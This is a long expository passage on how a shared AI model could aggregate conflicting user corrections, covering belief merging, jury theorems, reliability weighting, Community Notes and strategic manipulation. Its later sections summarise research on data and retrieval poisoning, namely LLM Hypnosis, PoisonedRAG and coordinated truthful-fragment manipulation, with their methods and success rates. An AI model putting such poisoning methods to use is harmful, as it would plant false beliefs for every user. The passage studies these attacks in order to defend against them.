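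The organizers' announcement might also lead users to change their own reports. The provider could then either merge the revised reports or revise the old merged answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dietrich and List proved an impossibility theorem about whether these two procedures give the same result, so the provider cannot assume that they do. It would be safer to ask users for new reports after important evidence appears.

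### The cost of finding the nearest account

Listing every account is easy for the film but quickly becomes impractical as the number of claims grows. Without constraints, 20 yes-or-no claims allow about a million combinations, and 40 allow about a trillion.

No known algorithm for deciding whether a claim follows from the merged result is fast in every case. With summed Hamming or drastic distances, this problem is complete for the complexity class Θ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems a program could solve in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to a perfect solver for NP problems. With leximax and Hamming distances, it is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, which allows a polynomial number of calls. Both versions appear to be harder than ordinary logical deduction.

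Konieczny, Lagniez and Marquis write in *Boosting Distance-Based Revision using SAT Encodings* that belief revision has almost no practical applications after more than 30 years of study, partly because of its computational complexity.

Modern solvers can still handle many large cases. A maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver takes some conditions that must hold and others that it may break for a penalty, and finds the solution with the smallest total penalty. *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) expresses the summed Hamming rule in this form. The constraints must hold, and the penalty for breaking each majority verdict is its margin. For the film, the penalties are 5 for "won A", 1 for "won B" and 5 for "did not win both", so the solver breaks "won B".

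Conati and colleagues run the solver twice to find out whether any winning account includes a particular claim. The first run finds the lowest possible penalty. The second requires the claim to be true and checks whether the lowest penalty stays the same. To learn whether the claim is true in every winning account, a provider can use the same method to check whether any winning account includes its denial.

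This approach suits a service with many users because the solver needs only the margin for each claim. A million complete reports about three claims reduce to three numbers, so the difficulty depends mainly on how many claims there are and how the constraints link them. This reduction does not work for reports such as "it won A or B", which are not simple lists of answers. In *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, the same researchers tested their solvers on real preference data and found that the solvers could handle much larger problems than an earlier method.

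In *SAT Encodings for Distance-Based Belief Merging Operators*, Konieczny, Lagniez and Marquis tested merging on 150 problems adapted from course timetabling. Each problem had between 5 and 15 reports and more than 1,000 variables. An earlier program could handle only about 20 variables. Their program finds the lowest score, then produces a formula that is true only of accounts with that score, so later questions need only ordinary logical deduction. This suits a shared model because the provider does the computationally demanding step once, and many users can then ask about the result.

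Adding distances was much faster than leximax. With sums, the program finished all 150 problems, each in under four minutes. On the 25 problems with 15 reports, it took an average of 22 seconds with summed Hamming distances, while leximax finished only 18 of them within the 15-minute limit. The problems were about timetable preferences, so the results show how large a problem the solvers can handle, but real disputes over facts may be harder or easier to solve.

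An alternative that needs less computation is to choose the user-reported account with the lowest total distance. This is the average-voter rule, which Umberto Grandi proposed in 2012. For the film it gives "only A", the same as full merging. It never returns an account that nobody reported, so it can miss a better compromise. If the reports are partial, there may be no complete account to choose.

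### Merging before the model writes

Language models often combine conflicting documents while writing, which makes it hard to tell how they settled a disagreement. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) settled the disagreements before writing the summary. They used critics' reviews of 914 films, about 94 short ones per film. A language model recorded whether each review was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as the plot, the script and the performances. A merging program then found the set of verdicts with the lowest total distance from the reviews, averaging any sets that tied. Finally, a language model turned each verdict into a sentence and combined the sentences into a summary.

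The comparison method, Fusion-of-N, gave the model all the reviews and had it write a combined summary directly. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries out of 10 on several qualities, including whether they showed disagreements among critics and whether the reviews supported the summaries' claims.

| Model writing the summary | Shows disagreement: direct | Shows disagreement: merged first | Supported by reviews: direct | Supported by reviews: merged first |
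|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 8.11 | 8.52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 8.73 | 8.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 8.19 | 8.17 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 4.96 | 8.31 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 2.16 | 7.94 |

Merging first helped the two LLaMA models a great deal, made little difference to the Qwen models, and made GPT-5 worse at showing disagreement. The LLaMA models probably improved partly because merging made their task easier. In one example, both responded to the full set of reviews with code or instructions instead of a summary. With merging, they had to combine only seven short sentences.

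The scores for showing disagreement are also hard to interpret. The instructions for the writing step describe each merged verdict only as positive or negative, so they leave out how many critics disagreed. A summary that praises the performances but criticizes the plot contrasts two aspects of the film without showing whether critics disagreed about either one.

The experiment is also a weak test of whether merging keeps answers coherent. The seven aspects have no obvious logical links, and without constraints, the account with the lowest summed Hamming distance is just the majority verdict on each aspect. A better test for factual corrections would use linked claims, like those about the two prizes, and check whether the model's answers agreed with the merged account and with one another.

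## Weighting reports by their likely accuracy

Merging finds the account closest to users' reports, but that account is worth adopting only if the reports tend to be true. Condorcet, who found the voting cycles described earlier, also worked out when a majority is likely to be right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, n, answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right with the same probability p, above one-half but below one, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as n grows. That chance is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

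If each of the eleven users is right about a given prize with probability 0.7, the majority is right 92% of the time. With 101 users, the figure is over 99.99%. But if each user is right with probability 0.4, a majority of eleven is right only 25% of the time, and adding users lowers that percentage further.

Some of the conditions can be looser. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, note that people's accuracy can vary as long as the average is above one-half, and that a majority can still be more accurate than a single person when opinion leaders have limited influence.

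The theorem gives the majority's chance of being right before anyone counts the votes. Once the votes are in, that chance depends on the margin. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵐ, where m is the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right with probability 0.7. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is 8–6.

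The 8–3 vote gives the film a 98.6% chance of having won A. The 6–5 vote gives it a 70% chance of having won B, which is no better than asking one user. If users' errors about the two prizes are independent, "both" has a probability of 69% and "only A" about 30%, so the best guess is "both". Premise-based voting also chose "both", while merging chose "only A". But if each prize had five nominees and the film had a one-in-five prior chance of winning each, the probability that it won B falls to 37%, and "only A" becomes the best guess at 60%.

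### When to vote on the premises

Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how often each voting procedure gives the right answer about "won both". For the table, we assume that users infer this claim from their beliefs about the two prizes.

| What the film really won | Right if users vote on each prize | Right if users vote on "won both" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.0% | 47.3% |
| Only A | 92.8% | 98.5% |
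| Only B | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| Neither | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If the film won both prizes, a user who has a 0.7 chance of being right about each will say so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is below one-half, so by the jury theorem a direct vote becomes less accurate as more users vote. It succeeds 47% of the time with eleven users and only about 2% of the time with 10,001. Premise-based voting needs a majority to be right about each prize, but the two majorities need not be the same people. With eleven users it succeeds with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, and it improves as more users vote.

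If the film won only A, a user wrongly says it won both only when they are right about A and wrong about B, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each user is therefore right about "won both" 79% of the time, and a majority is right 98.5% of the time. Premise-based voting fails when the majority is right about A and wrong about B, which happens about 7% of the time.

Some of these successes are accidental. When the film won only A, a user who thinks it won only B is wrong about both prizes but right that it didn't win both. Such luck is of little use to a shared model, because people will also ask it about each prize. Premise-based voting gets all three claims right 85% of the time, whichever prizes the film won.

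Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise-based voting is better than a direct vote at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, a direct vote can do better when there are few voters, they are not very accurate, and the conclusion is initially unlikely. For the eleven users, the direct vote is better if the film's starting chance of winning each prize is below about 26%. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalized this model and found that, under some reasonable conditions, premise-based voting tracks the truth better than any other procedure.

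A provider should therefore usually hold the vote on the premises, unless users have separate evidence about the conclusion.

### What merging and medians can find

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, extended the jury theorem to reports that leave several accounts open. They assume that users are independent, that all users have the same chance of including any particular account in their report, and that they are more likely to include the true account than any false one. As the number of users grows, the true account becomes almost certain to appear in more reports than any other. A merging rule that adds drastic distances selects the account that appears in the most reports, so with enough users it almost certainly selects the true one.

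Adding Hamming distances can select a false account. Suppose the film won both prizes, and of 100 users, 40 say "both", 35 say "only A" and 25 say "neither". The true account is the most common report, so the drastic distance selects it. Adding Hamming distances selects "only A" instead, because its total is 105 against 145 for "both" if all three claims count, or 65 against 85 if only the two prizes do. Leximax with Hamming distances can fail too. All of these rules meet the nine merging postulates, so meeting them does not guarantee that a rule finds the truth.

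Everaere and colleagues also simulated how many reports the drastic rule needs. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 possible accounts. When each report included the true account with probability 0.7 and each false one with probability 0.4, fewer than 50 reports were enough to identify the truth more than 90% of the time. With seven facts and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, the rule needed 800 reports. Vague reports that almost always include the truth can therefore be less useful than specific ones that miss it more often.

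Dietrich and List studied the median rule, which for yes-or-no claims is just majority voting. For numbers, they call a person competent if the chance of guessing too low and the chance of guessing too high are each below one-half. Someone who guesses a museum's founding year too low 45% of the time, too high 45% of the time and exactly right 10% of the time would qualify. If people are independent, equally accurate and competent on every claim, the median's chance of being correct rises toward certainty as the group grows. Contradictions between the medians then become vanishingly rare, because the true answers don't contradict one another.

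But users can be competent on each premise without being competent on the conclusion. If they are right about each prize with probability 0.7 and the film won both, most will accept A, most will accept B, and 51% will deny "won both". With many users, the majority verdicts will almost certainly contradict each other. Adding more users removes the contradiction only if accuracy on each prize is above about 0.707, the square root of one-half. Merging still gives the correct answer at 0.7, because "both" is the most common report and the Hamming and drastic distances each select it.

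Dietrich and List call the assumptions of this first theorem very unrealistic. In a second version, people tend to be competent, but the available evidence sometimes misleads them. Larger groups are still more reliable, but they no longer approach certainty. For example, suppose users are right 70% of the time when the evidence is good, but a misleading article reduces this to 30% in one case out of ten. Overall, one user is right 66% of the time and a majority of eleven is right about 84% of the time, but no majority, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time.

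### Why users make the same mistakes

The most obvious problem is copying. If the five users who reported "only A" all read the same web page, they amount to one source. Counting that page once changes the vote on A from 8–3 to 4–3 and the vote on B from 6–5 to 6–1. Prize B is then nearly certain, and prize A is in doubt.

People can also share a misconception without copying each other. They might confuse a nomination with a win, or one prize with another of a similar name. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that assuming voters are independent is in fundamental tension with assuming they are competent. Users who read the same article may understand or misread it independently, but if the article is wrong, careful readers are more likely to be wrong than right.

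The people who send corrections are also not a random sample of users. If 100,000 people see a correct answer, 2% of them mistakenly think it is wrong, and 1% of those write in, the provider receives 20 unanimous corrections, all false. If the answer had been wrong and half the readers had noticed, the same response rate would have produced 500. A provider can therefore learn more by comparing the number of corrections with the number of people who saw the answer. It could also put the question to a random sample of all users.

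Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a vote. Nine AI models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and used a standard formula for the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

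Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Eleven users with that correlation would also be worth about 2.2 votes. At a correlation of 0.1, the eleven users would be worth 5.5 votes, and a million users only 10.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if they had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Some items were ambiguous, so the majority of 100 people may not always have been right. But the effective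 number of independent judges was still only 2.0 in a different test with definite answers.

Human users may be more independent than AI models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the annotators were labeling sentences for a dataset, and users who look up the same fact online could easily be less independent.

Full agreement can therefore be a warning. Eleven independent users who are each right 70% of the time would all give the same answer only 2% of the time. If they do all agree, either the question is easier than that accuracy implies or the users have something in common. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing the observed disagreement with the amount expected from independent advisers, given the difficulty of the questions and each adviser's accuracy. Less disagreement than expected is evidence of shared errors.

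### Giving reliable users more weight

If the provider knows how accurate each user is, it can give each one the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

The provider adds the weights of the users who accept a claim, subtracts the weights of those who deny it, and accepts the claim if the total is positive. Each user's weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user is right. An independent report multiplies the odds of the claim by p/(1 − p) if it supports the claim and divides them by the same amount if it denies it. Taking logarithms turns these steps into addition and subtraction. If one answer was more likely to begin with, the provider also adds the logarithm of the claim's starting odds.

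With natural logarithms, a user who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One 90% user outweighs two 70% users but not three. A user who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that user's denial of a claim counts in its favor. Suppose that, of the five users who deny that the film won B, one works for the festival and is right 90% of the time. The weights then total 5.08 in favor and 5.59 against, so the model would conclude that the film won only A.

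Terzopoulou and Endriss prove in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* that these weights are the best possible for a conclusion that depends on two premises, even if some people report on only one. They assume that people are independent, that each premise is equally likely to be true or false, and that people who judge only one premise are more accurate than those who divide their attention between two. Under the last assumption, a user who corrects only prize B should have more influence on B than a user who reports on both prizes.

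Estimating p is difficult. Someone who is reliable about film prizes may be unreliable about medicine, and when p is close to 1, a small error in it changes the weight a lot. Raising an estimate from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight from 4.6 to 6.9, which is equivalent to adding nearly three users with an accuracy of 0.7. Equal weights don't avoid the problem. Liberatore (2022) points out in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* that they assume all the sources are equally reliable, and there may be no reason to believe that.

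Providers could learn the weights from past questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for the probability of events from a prediction market. A simple program learned from 160 questions how to weight the models. On 94 later questions, its forecasts were more accurate than those of any individual model or of simple methods such as the average and the median. A neural network did about equally well, so most of the benefit probably came from the weights rather than from more complicated ways of combining the forecasts.

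Weights learned this way are only as good as the test questions. The training data for some of Douven's models probably included the outcomes of older events. The accuracy gap between large commercial models and smaller ones was 35.8% on the full set of questions, but only 8.9% on events after every model's training had ended. A provider would make the same mistake if it tested users on facts they could easily look up and then trusted them on facts they could not.

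### Estimating reliability and truth together

Usually the provider knows neither who is reliable nor which claims are true. Truth discovery methods estimate both from the reports. The best-known one is by Dawid and Skene, from 1979, and a simple version has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each claim is true from the share of users who accept it.
2. Estimate each user's accuracy, pᵢ, as the average probability that their answers are right.
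3. Recalculate the probability of each claim using the weights log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A user's reports get more weight the more often that user agrees with other reliable users. Estimating reliability this way requires many answers from each user. The film alone provides only two independent answers per user, which is too few to tell a careful user from a lucky one.

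Shared errors are a more serious problem, because users who make the same mistakes will appear reliable. Suppose five users answer the same ten questions. Three copy a web page that gets about half of them wrong, and two check the facts themselves and are always right. The majority answer matches the page every time. The program will rate the copiers as nearly perfect and the careful users as right only half the time, so the careful users will get no weight. More questions of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in these ratings.

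Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method on the panel of AI judges. On the main test it was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less than a plain majority vote. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the score to only 72.2%. Across four tests, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and a panel of independent judges. Douven got better results, but they are consistent with Kohli's because that experiment combined probabilities from a more varied group of models on a different task.

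A provider can reduce the problem by including some questions whose answers it has already verified. In the web page example, even a few such questions on which the page was wrong would show that the people who copied it were less reliable than they seemed.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another approach is to look for agreement that shared opinions cannot explain. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, is the largest system that works this way. Users write notes to add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X displays a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

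*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generously this user rates notes. The two f terms represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product is positive if the user and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's appeal after allowing for the other terms. X displays the note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

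The program chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on iᵤ and iₙ than on the viewpoints, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint whenever it can. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the ratings and iₙ stays low. It cannot account for approval from both sides, because any value that raises the prediction for one side lowers it for the other, so the program has to raise iₙ instead. A thousand votes from one side may therefore count for less than a much smaller number from both.

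The available evidence on accuracy is encouraging. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and others in which notes agreed with professional fact-checkers much more often than not. The 98% figure covers only one subject, on which good medical sources were easy to find.

The system's main drawback is that it usually reaches no verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that only 10.0% of 437,396 notes written before mid-July 2024 were ever displayed, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. *Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. The shortage of raters may be getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), note submissions rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of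 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%.

Notes that earn a "helpful" rating often earn it late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports an average delay of 21.7 hours after a note is written, with a median of 6.2 hours. Historically, a post has had about 80% of its engagement before a note appears. Delay would matter less for a language model, because people may ask about the same fact for years, but the lack of verdicts would leave most errors uncorrected.

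The method also depends on finding the right division between users. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X represents each viewpoint as a single number, which places everyone on one line. This suits a society with two political camps, but a dispute about a film prize might have no camps, or might divide fans of rival directors who are spread evenly along the political line. Even when the camps are real, a misconception they share would pass, and a true correction that embarrasses one of them might never reach the threshold.

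### Weighing evidence instead of people

The most direct way to avoid counting one source several times is to count sources instead of users. The provider asks each user for evidence, groups the reports by where the information came from, and then calculates

log odds of the claim = log starting odds + Σ log [P(eⱼ if the claim is true) / P(eⱼ if it is false)]

Each eⱼ is a separate piece of evidence, and the fraction compares its probability if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. A second user who cites the same page adds nothing to the total, but a user who finds a new source can change it. If the festival's official list of winners is right 99% of the time, its weight is 4.60. That is more than the total for five independent users who are each right 70% of the time (4.24), but less than the total for six (5.08).

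Weighting reports by their likely accuracy would help with the biases in who sends corrections, since 20 complaints without evidence would count for little and one complaint with a good source could be enough. In the tests described earlier, LatticeMind, which compares evidence, did much better than a majority vote.

But sources can copy one another too. Grouping reports by web address would still count ten news sites that reprint the same agency report as ten pieces of evidence, and it wouldn't reveal that a web page might have taken the fact from an AI model that had it wrong. A member of staff or another AI model also has to check that each source supports the claim and estimate how reliable it is, and errors in those estimates affect every user's answers. Some people are also right without being able to cite anything. An engineer may be the only person who remembers why a bridge closed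 for a week in 1994, and a system that counts only published evidence would ignore the engineer's correction.

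## Lying, coordination and fake accounts

Weighting reports by their likely accuracy works only if users say what they believe, and some have reasons not to. A company might want the model's answers to include the claim that its product won an award. A user who is convinced of one fact might also lie about another to bring the model's answer closer to what they think is true.

### One user's lie

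Premise-based voting concludes that the film won both prizes, but "won B" passes by only one vote, 6–5. Suppose one of the three users who believe "only B" cares most about getting the model to deny that the film won both. If that user reports "neither" instead, the vote on B becomes 5–6, and the model concludes that the film won only A. The user gets the denial they wanted, but the model also rejects their belief that the film won B.

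Dietrich and List (2005) call such a user outcome-oriented in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*. A reason-oriented user cares only about the verdicts on the premises, here the two prizes, and would gain nothing from this lie. If all users are reason-oriented, premise-based voting is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they believe.

If all users are outcome-oriented, the eight who deny "won both" do best by denying that the film won either prize, since that gives the conclusion the least chance of passing. Each prize then fails 3–8, and the model says that the film won neither, although all eleven users believe it won at least one. The verdict on "won both" is the same as in a direct vote, and Dietrich and List prove that this always happens when outcome-oriented users follow these strategies. Their example is a university tenure committee,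 which may need only the conclusion, but a shared model also has to answer questions about each prize.

### Which rules remove the incentive to lie

Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a user who disagrees with the verdict on some claim could reverse it by sending a false report. They prove that if a rule handles every combination of coherent, complete reports, it is non-manipulable exactly when it is independent and monotonic. A rule is monotonic if extra support for a claim never causes the rule to reject that claim.

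Under a rule with both properties, what a user says about prize B affects only the verdict on B, and lying about B can only push that verdict away from the user's view. If the rule is not independent, then in at least one case a user can change the verdict on B by changing what they say about something else. One of the two possible verdicts matches the user's view of B, so if an honest report leads to the other, the user has a reason to lie.

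Majority voting on each claim is therefore non-manipulable, but it can produce contradictions. Requiring support from eight of the eleven users is non-manipulable and coherent but leaves prize B undecided. For richly linked claims, such as the order of the fire, the flood and the siege, Dietrich and List prove that only a dictatorship is non-manipulable if the results must be coherent and complete and each claim must be able to come out either way.

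The claims about the film are less tightly linked, so the unanimity rule also qualifies, but its result would be that the film won neither prize. If users could also vote on the constraint that "won both" means winning A and B, only a dictatorship would qualify in the film case too.

When users disagree about a single number, taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as each user wants the answer to be close to their own figure. Suppose five users say that a museum opened in 1880, 1882, 1885, 1890 and 1891. If the last user claims 1991 instead, the median is still 1885, but the average rises by 20 years. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) connects this property of medians to the harder problem of fitting a line to people's reports, where accuracy trades off against protection from lying.

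### Lying to a merging rule

Merging gives up independence, so a lie can sometimes reverse the verdict on a single claim. Everaere and colleagues studied whether a lie can make the merged result fit the user's whole report better. They measured fit in three ways: whether at least one winning account fits the report, whether all of them do, and what share of them do. They also tried a fourth measure, closeness, which counts the claims on which the user's view differs from the nearest winning account.

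| Merging rule | Complete report, first three measures | Partial report, first three measures | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance | Strategy-proof | Strategy-proof | Manipulable, even with two complete reports |
| Hamming, sum | Strategy-proof | Manipulable in general | Manipulable, even with two complete reports |
| Hamming, leximax | Manipulable in general | Manipulable | Manipulable, even with two complete reports |

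Adding Hamming distances is safe for complete reports because of the triangle inequality, which means that going from one account to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If a user whose true view is "both" reports something else, the score of "both" rises by at least as much as the score of any other account, so the lie cannot help "both" overtake a rival.

This protection disappears when a user knows only part of the answer. Suppose two users report "only B", one reports "both", and a fourth knows only that the film won A. If the fourth user reports only the A win, "only B" wins with the lower score, 3 against 4 for "both", and the model denies that the film won A. If the fourth user falsely claims to know that the film won both prizes, the two answers tie at 4, and the model no longer rules out the A win. Most corrections mention only one fact, so a provider that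 adds Hamming distances will rarely have the complete reports this protection requires.

Drastic distance avoids that problem, but it still gives users a reason to vote for the lesser evil. Suppose five users report "both", four report "only A", and one believes "neither". If the last user reports honestly, "both" wins, which that user believes is wrong on all three claims. If the user reports "only A" instead, it ties with "both", and the user disagrees with "only A" on just one claim.

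### Choosing which claims to raise

Users can also influence the result without lying, by choosing which claims to raise. If the eleven users vote on "won A" and "won B", the majority verdicts imply that the film won both prizes. If they vote only on "won A" and "won both", the verdicts are yes and no, so the result is "only A". Voting only on "won B" and "won both" gives "only B".

In *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2003), Franz Dietrich shows that independence, which means deciding each claim only from the votes on that claim, protects the verdict on a listed claim when someone adds or removes others. Protecting the conclusions people infer from the verdicts requires a stronger form of independence. Dietrich proves that the only rules that meet this stronger condition and always give coherent, complete results are dictatorships and rules that always return the same answer.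 This holds for any list with at least two claims that are not trivially related. A provider can limit the problem by counting votes on the same full list of claims, regardless of which ones users mention.

### Groups and fake accounts

The theorems about strategy-proofness cover only one liar at a time. Suppose the three users who believe "only B" mainly want the model to accept the B win, and the provider adds Hamming distances. If one of them reports "both" instead, "only A" still wins, 12 to 14. If two do, "both" and "only A" tie at 12, and if all three do, "both" wins, 10 to 12. None of them could change the result alone, but the three could easily agree in a group chat to report "both".

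One person can get a similar effect by opening extra accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. In the film example, two fake accounts that report "both" are enough to tie with "only A", and three are enough to win.

The person behind these accounts might sincerely believe the film won both prizes. Strategy-proofness removes the incentive to misreport a belief, but it doesn't limit how many times someone can report it. The majority postulate guarantees that enough copies of a report will win. More generally, if a rule treats all accounts alike and enough accounts can change its result, fake accounts can change it too.

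The number of fake accounts an attacker needs depends on the margin. Under premise-based voting, two accounts that deny the B win are enough to turn a 6–5 vote for it into a 6–7 vote against it. If 1,000 honest users vote and 70% of them are right, the margin is 400 votes, so an attacker needs 401 accounts. But an obscure fact might attract only a few corrections, and then an attacker needs only a few accounts.

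Weighting users by accuracy can make fake accounts more effective. If the provider assumes that each report is independent and has a 70% chance of being right, three fake accounts making the same claim multiply its estimated odds of being true by almost 13. An attacker can also gain higher weights by sending true corrections on easy facts before sending a false one.

When a provider trains on feedback, extra copies of an answer can have a similar effect to extra voters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method tends to rank an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of people prefer "only A" to "both", so "only A" scores 0.6 and "both" scores 0.4. If a clumsy paraphrase of "both" is added, and everyone ranks it just below the original, "only A" still scores 0.6. But "both"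 wins 40% of comparisons with "only A" and all comparisons with the paraphrase, so its score rises to 0.7 and it ranks first, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Planting false facts in AI systems

*LLM Hypnosis* describes an attack that can plant false facts in a model for all its users, using only prompts and ratings. In one experiment, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples came from an attacker who wanted the model to accept false statements about invented things, such as an animal called a "wag". The share of two-choice questions on which the model favored the planted answer rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. It reached 97% when the attacker could write the training examples directly.

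The researchers then planted false financial news, such as a report that Apple had canceled a new iPhone. The model already favored the false version on about a third of the questions, probably because it was small and prone to making things up. With 250 to 1,000 examples from the attacker, that share rose to between 75% and 87%. Ordinary feedback weakened the effect only slightly. When 1,000 examples from the attacker were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones, the model favored the false version 85% of the time, and with 10,000 ordinary ones it did so 73% of the time.

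The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a provider that relied on such tests would not notice the attack. A later version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect persists with a second common training method. However, the main experiments used a model with only 7 billion parameters. The ordinary feedback also came from an existing dataset unrelated to the planted claims, so the experiments do not show what happens when honest users correct the same fact an attacker is trying to change.

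Shared stores are vulnerable because a model reads only the few texts that best match the question, so an attacker's texts have to outnumber only the true ones on that subject. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) added five false texts per question to a store of about 2.7 million, and the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. Rewording the questions and filtering out unnatural text did not stop the attack. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer ones may be less likely to accept false texts.

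An attacker may be able to mislead a model without writing anything false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) simulated a group of coordinated accounts that posted only true fragments, arranged to suggest a rumor. In one case, the posts described hostages in a Sydney café and separately mentioned 13 people. A model concluded there were 13 hostages, which none of the posts established. Across 1,090 rumors, 12 of the 14 models tested accepted the unsupported claim more than 65% of the time.

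Asking more models did not solve the problem. Acceptance stayed above 50% when Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five copies of a model, or had another model review the copies' reports and the original posts. Checking whether any single post directly supported the claim, and giving the model the result, helped more. This raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points in tests that also included claims that were not rumors.

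### Training rules that resist lying

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer, usually by asking them to compare pairs of answers. People can exaggerate in these comparisons. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two answers. The first answer gives each person a satisfaction of one-half. The second gives one person three-quarters and the other nothing. A method that maximizes average satisfaction chooses the first answer if both people are honest. But if the person who favors the second answer pretends to dislike everything the other person likes, the method chooses the second.

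Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove a limit on strategy-proof methods, which prevent this manipulation completely. In the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of people giving feedback. With eleven people, that is about 9%. The limit exists because a strategy-proof method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options, and either policy can produce very poor results.

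Their alternative is approximately strategy-proof. It estimates what each person values, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable estimate consistent with the data. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the model can vary each feature of its answers independently. The method also needs many comparisons from each person, but someone who corrects a chatbot may do so only once.

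*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion under different assumptions. It proves that voting separately on each question is strategy-proof, and so is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and gives that person's preferred answer. The worst-case loss from random dictatorship is unlimited, and occurs when a few people care intensely about something and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. But on four sets of real preferences, including 2,387 people's choices between language models' answers, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible satisfaction.

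Neither method suits linked facts. Voting on each question separately reintroduces the contradiction about the two prizes. If the model picked one of the eleven users at random for each of the three questions, its answers would contradict each other about 45% of the time. Picking one user for all three would keep the answers consistent, but the model would have a 5/11 chance of saying that the film won only A, a 3/11 chance of saying that it won both, and a 3/11 chance of saying that it won only B. These studies also measure how well the answers satisfy people, which is a poor measure of accuracy if people want the model to say something false.

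### Comparing the defenses

A provider can defend the shared answer by changing who may influence it, how much influence each user has, and what users must show first, but each of these defenses stops only some attacks.

| Defense | What it mainly stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | One person with many accounts | Real people who lie or coordinate | Privacy, and corrections from people who will not identify themselves |
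| Caps on influence | One account sending hundreds of ratings | Many accounts | Less use of accurate, prolific users |
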